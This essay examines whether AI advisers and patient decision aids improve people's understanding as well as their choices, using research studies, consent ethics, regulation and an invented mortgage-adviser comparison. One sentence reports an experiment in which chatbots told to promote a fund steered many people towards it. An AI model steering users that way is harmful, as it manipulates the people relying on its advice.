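In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as protein or fat. Each fact they needed, such as that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions. Participants answered the first alone, the second with an AI's help and the third alone again. For comparison, they answered other questions without the AI and learned only whether they were right.

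The researchers measured improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% right to 75% right would score 0.5, because they gained 25 of the 50 percentage points available.

| What the AI provided | Improvement with the AI's help | Improvement afterwards, alone | Improvement afterwards with no AI at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
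| The same, after the participant's own first answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People made better decisions when the AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation, but they learned no more than they did without the AI. Making them answer before seeing the recommendation didn't help them learn. They did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves, and the researchers got the same result with a new group.

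A mortgage adviser could copy the third design by stating the monthly saving, the exit charge and the break-even point, then leaving the borrower to work out whether to switch. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if some of that information were wrong, because the simulated AI never made a mistake. People who don't enjoy thinking hard also learned less from the design (0.26, compared with 0.39 for those who do), and the researchers tested learning only immediately afterwards.

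More recent studies have also mostly found that people can do well with an AI without knowing more afterwards. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw an AI's suggestions, although the vast majority did not read every explanation in detail. The overview *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned. In another experiment, software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz and finished no faster.

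People who perform well with an AI can perform poorly without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage after it was removed. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had used an AI for maths problems did worse and gave up more readily after the researchers took it away.

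Losing a little skill may not matter to someone who chooses a mortgage once every four years. But if a new job comes up after they have stopped consulting the adviser, they have to decide alone whether to sell, and following its recommendation will not have taught them that selling within 24 months loses money.

People can sometimes learn when to trust an AI by seeing how its advice turns out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) pooled studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people saw explanations but never learned the outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they saw both explanations and outcomes, it did 0.3 better, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. The studies also differed in other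 ways, so learning the outcomes may not explain the difference. Borrowers rarely get this feedback in time to use it, because they may not know for two years or more whether switching left them better off.

Telling people when an AI is likely to be wrong may be a substitute for helping them understand it. In the income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw how accurate the AI was for similar cases were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only its predictions. They didn't rate their understanding of the AI any higher, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

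### Trials of patient decision aids

The largest body of evidence on whether informing people changes their decisions comes from patient decision aids. These booklets, websites and other materials explain the options and their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

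Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge by an average of 11.9 points out of 100. Patients were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Both results are encouraging, but the second partly overlaps with the first because a patient has to be informed to count. The figure can rise because patients know more, even if every patient chooses the same treatment they would have chosen without the aid.

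A well-informed group and a poorly informed one can act at almost the same rate. *Effect of evidence based risk information on "informed choice"* (Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues, 2011) describes a German trial in which 1,577 people aged 50 to 75 received either standard information about bowel cancer screening or a fuller account of the evidence on its risks. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2011), a French cancer website, 59.6% of those given the fuller account had good knowledge, compared with 16.2% of the others, but the proportions who attended screening or planned to were 72.4% and 72.9% respectively.

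People's knowledge may be only weakly related to what they want to do. Mann, Kellar and colleagues (2010) looked for reasons why better-informed people in a trial had been no more or less likely to attend diabetes screening, in *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions*. Among 407 people, intention to attend correlated at 0.64 with attitude to screening but only 0.13 with knowledge, and knowledge and attitude were essentially unrelated.

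More information may also fail to change decisions about money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. The AI advisers shared more facts than the human ones and justified their recommendations more often. Participants found the AI advisers more convincing, but donations did not differ between the groups. The participants may have learned something from the facts, or they may have already decided how much to give.

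Better-informed people sometimes act differently. Sian Smith and colleagues tested a bowel screening decision aid for Australians with little formal education. ecancer's *Informed choice less effective in getting people to do bowel cancer test* (2011) reports that people who received the aid were better able to make an informed choice than those who received the government's booklet, but fewer completed the test.

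It is hard to say whether these were better decisions. The commentary *A decision aid to support informed choice about bowel cancer screening* notes that regular use of the test cuts deaths from bowel cancer by up to 27%, so lower uptake could lead to more deaths. *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial on the trial by Bekker (2010), warned that accepting informed-choice programmes uncritically may do more harm than good. But someone who understands that the test reduces deaths and still declines because they dislike it has made the kind of choice that decision aids are meant to allow. Whether the aid succeeded depends on whether its purpose was to prevent cancer deaths or to help people choose for themselves.

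There is much less evidence that decision aids lead to better results in people's lives. The Cochrane review found no difference in how much patients regretted their decisions and calls for more research on whether they stick to the option they chose. Two recent trials of aids for patients with arthritis also leave the link between understanding and results uncertain.

Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 surgeons in Denmark either to use a decision aid with patients or to run their usual consultations (*Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*). Among 581 patients, 43% of those whose surgeons used the aid were well informed and received the treatment they preferred, compared with 44% of the others. But the aid did not make patients better informed (58% were well informed in both groups), so the trial is better evidence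 about that aid than about whether knowledge improves decisions.

A US trial had better results but didn't measure whether its aid improved knowledge. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) gave 201 patients educational material. Some of them also saw an AI's personal predictions of the benefits and risks of a knee replacement and were asked about their preferences. After six to nine months, the patients with the AI aid had less regret (18 compared with 27) and healthier knees (69.5 compared with 47), both on 100-point scales.

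The educational material included a four-question test, but the researchers left the knowledge questions out of their decision-quality questionnaire, partly because they would have made it much longer for patients. The AI aid may have helped by improving understanding, clarifying preferences or changing the conversation with the surgeon. The gain in knee health is surprisingly large, given that about the same share of each group had a knee replacement. Patients knew which aid they had received, which could have affected how they rated their knees.

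### Trusting an adviser without understanding the advice

Some people would object that users don't need to understand advice if they have good reason to trust the adviser. For example, most people who take antibiotics couldn't explain how the drugs work, and would do worse if they refused to take them until they could.

Judging advice with only a little understanding can even lead to worse decisions than simply following it. Suppose an adviser tells 100 borrowers to switch mortgages, and switching is right for 90 of them. If everyone follows the advice, 90 decide correctly. Now suppose each borrower studies the advice and follows it only if convinced. If 9 of the 90 wrongly reject it and 5 of the other 10 rightly reject it, 81 + 5 = 86 decide correctly, four fewer than if everyone had followed it.

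This argument works only if the adviser is trustworthy and users have some evidence of this, such as an independent audit. A conversation with the adviser is poor evidence. In the Bayreuth investment experiment, researchers told chatbots which fund to promote, and the chatbots steered many people towards it.

Even a trustworthy adviser can't account for facts that only the user knows. Suppose 100 borrowers receive advice that is wrong for ten of them because they will sell within 24 months, and eight of those ten already expect to. If all 100 know that selling that soon loses money, the eight can decline and the 90 for whom the advice is right can accept it, so 98 decide correctly. They don't need to know how the adviser compared lenders or calculated the saving. Users therefore benefit most from understanding when the advice stops applying and what information the adviser lacked.

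Medical ethicists have a related dispute about how much people must understand before they can consent to research. On the standard view, researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only if the participant understands them. Many trial participants can't name a single risk, so on this view much of the consent given in trials would be invalid.

Gopal Sreenivasan (2003) argued in *Does informed consent to research require comprehension?* that researchers should aim for full comprehension but not require it of every participant. Turning away a willing patient who fails a quiz could deprive them of a trial that is in their interest.

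Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021), in *Informed consent: What must be disclosed and what must be understood?*, argue that researchers must disclose more than participants need to understand. Researchers must disclose important facts because withholding them can wrongly control someone's choice. Participants need to understand only that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be agreeing to. It can therefore be acceptable to enrol someone who has not understood everything the researchers had to tell them.

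A defender of the standard view could reply that disclosure does little to protect people who don't understand it. A participant who has been told the truth about a trial but still believes it offers proven treatment may be agreeing to something quite different from what will happen. The dispute is partly about which mistakes are serious enough to change what a person is agreeing to.

For an AI adviser, Millum and Bromwich's distinction suggests that developers should disclose the new mortgage's lock-in to everyone, but shouldn't stop a borrower from switching because they answered a question about it wrongly. A wrong answer is a reason to explain the lock-in again. The ethical dispute doesn't settle whether comprehension is worth measuring, because it concerns when consent is valid, and people can validly consent to a bad deal.

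### Laws that refer to understanding

Some laws require AI systems to be understandable, but mostly to professionals. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is meant to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but this condition still applies because it is in the statute. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption.

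Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output correctly, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. This requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so developers should check which date now applies to their product.

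Neither law requires anyone to test whether users understood a particular recommendation. An adviser could have thorough documentation and still leave most borrowers unaware of the exit charge. The FCA's rules on consumer understanding are closer to what a comprehension test measures, because they concern how customers understand a firm's communications.

### Joining knowledge, attitude and behaviour

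In health screening, *A measure of informed choice* (Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie, 2001) combines comprehension with action. It defines an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values and leads to matching behaviour. The measure has a knowledge test, a scale for attitudes to the screening test and a record of whether the person was screened.

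The measure of informed choice combines knowledge, attitude and action. Each has two possible values, and only two of the eight combinations count as informed. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* applies the measure to breast screening. A woman makes an informed choice if she has adequate knowledge and either likes the idea of screening and attends, or dislikes it and does not attend, so declining can also count as a success.

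Measuring understanding as well as uptake can reveal a problem that uptake alone would not show. In *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, nearly all the women had positive attitudes to screening for these inherited blood disorders, and most acted on them. But only 30.6% made an informed choice, because knowledge was low.

The results depend heavily on how much patients must know to count as informed. In *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, joint replacement patients counted as informed if they answered at least 60% of the knowledge questions correctly, but spine patients needed only 40%. By these standards, 70% of the joint patients and 41% of the spine patients were informed and received the treatment they preferred. The gap would probably have been wider if the spine patients had also needed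 60%. Researchers should therefore publish the knowledge scores alongside the percentage of patients who met both criteria.

The original measure also doesn't record whether people thought about their choice. A woman might know the facts and approve of screening, but attend only because the clinic had already booked her in. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study, therefore uses a version that also measures deliberation.

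For the mortgage adviser, the borrower's plans are more useful to measure than their attitudes to switching. After the comprehension test, developers can ask, "Do you expect to sell within the next two years?" and "Would you accept another four-year lock-in to save this much?" A borrower who passes the test, expects to sell next spring and keeps the old deal has made an informed choice. If the same borrower switches, they may have a good reason, such as thinking the sale will probably fall through, or they may know the rule but have failed to apply it to themselves.

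### Two advisers with the same action rate

Suppose two mortgage advisers each have 1,000 users, and 700 of each adviser's users switch. The users take the same comprehension test before they sign anything. To pass, they have to know every primary point in the answer key. These are invented results:

| | Adviser A: passed | Adviser A: failed | Adviser B: passed | Adviser B: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
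| Switched | 600 | 100 | 150 | 550 |
| Did not switch | 240 | 60 | 240 | 60 |

Both advisers have an action rate of 70%, but 86% of the people who followed A's advice to switch had understood it, compared with 21% of those who followed B's. Across all users, the pass rates are 84% for A and 39% for B.

Developers should publish all four combinations as shares of the users tested, as Pedersen and colleagues did in the Danish trial. In the decision-aid group, 43% of patients were well informed and received their preferred treatment, 27% received it without being well informed, 15% were well informed but did not receive it, and 15% were not well informed and did not receive it. The 43% figure alone would not have shown whether the main problem was knowledge or treatment.

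Developers of an AI adviser should show the table beside the action rate for untested users. If many people invited to take the test did not respond, developers can also report how many of them switched, because the log covers them too.

B's developers should first contact the 550 people who switched on its advice without understanding it, while those people can still withdraw. The developers should explain the point each person missed and ask whether they want to go ahead. Many will, which is their decision. If 10% of this group sell within 24 months, with sales spread evenly, 55 of B's users will lose a total of about £99,000. The same calculation for A gives 10 people and £18,000. B's developers also need to find out which points people missed and whether the adviser ever stated them.

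The 240 people who understood the advice and turned it down should not count against either adviser. Developers should ask for their reasons without trying to change their minds. If many say they are planning to move, the adviser should ask about that before recommending anything. If they point out a cost that the adviser overlooked, the recommendation needs to change, and a clearer explanation wouldn't help.

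The 60 who failed the test and did not switch may have missed a gain of £3,600. Some may have thought, for example, that the exit charge was due every year. Others may have sensibly decided not to sign something they didn't understand. A clearer explanation would help both groups, but developers should judge it by whether more of these people understand the advice, not by whether more switch, since some may still have good reasons to stay.

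People who understood the advice and switched need the least attention, but developers should still check a sample of their cases. A user can fully understand a bad recommendation, or know that selling early loses money but forget this when a job offer arrives. The adviser could easily remind users of the loss if they later say they are moving.

Among B's users, 38% of those who passed the test switched, compared with 90% of those who failed. Understanding the recommendation may have put people off, or people who already had doubts may have read the advice more carefully. B's developers can find out by showing a random half of new users a clearer explanation of the same recommendation, then comparing how many in each half switch and how many of those who plan to sell soon keep their old deal.
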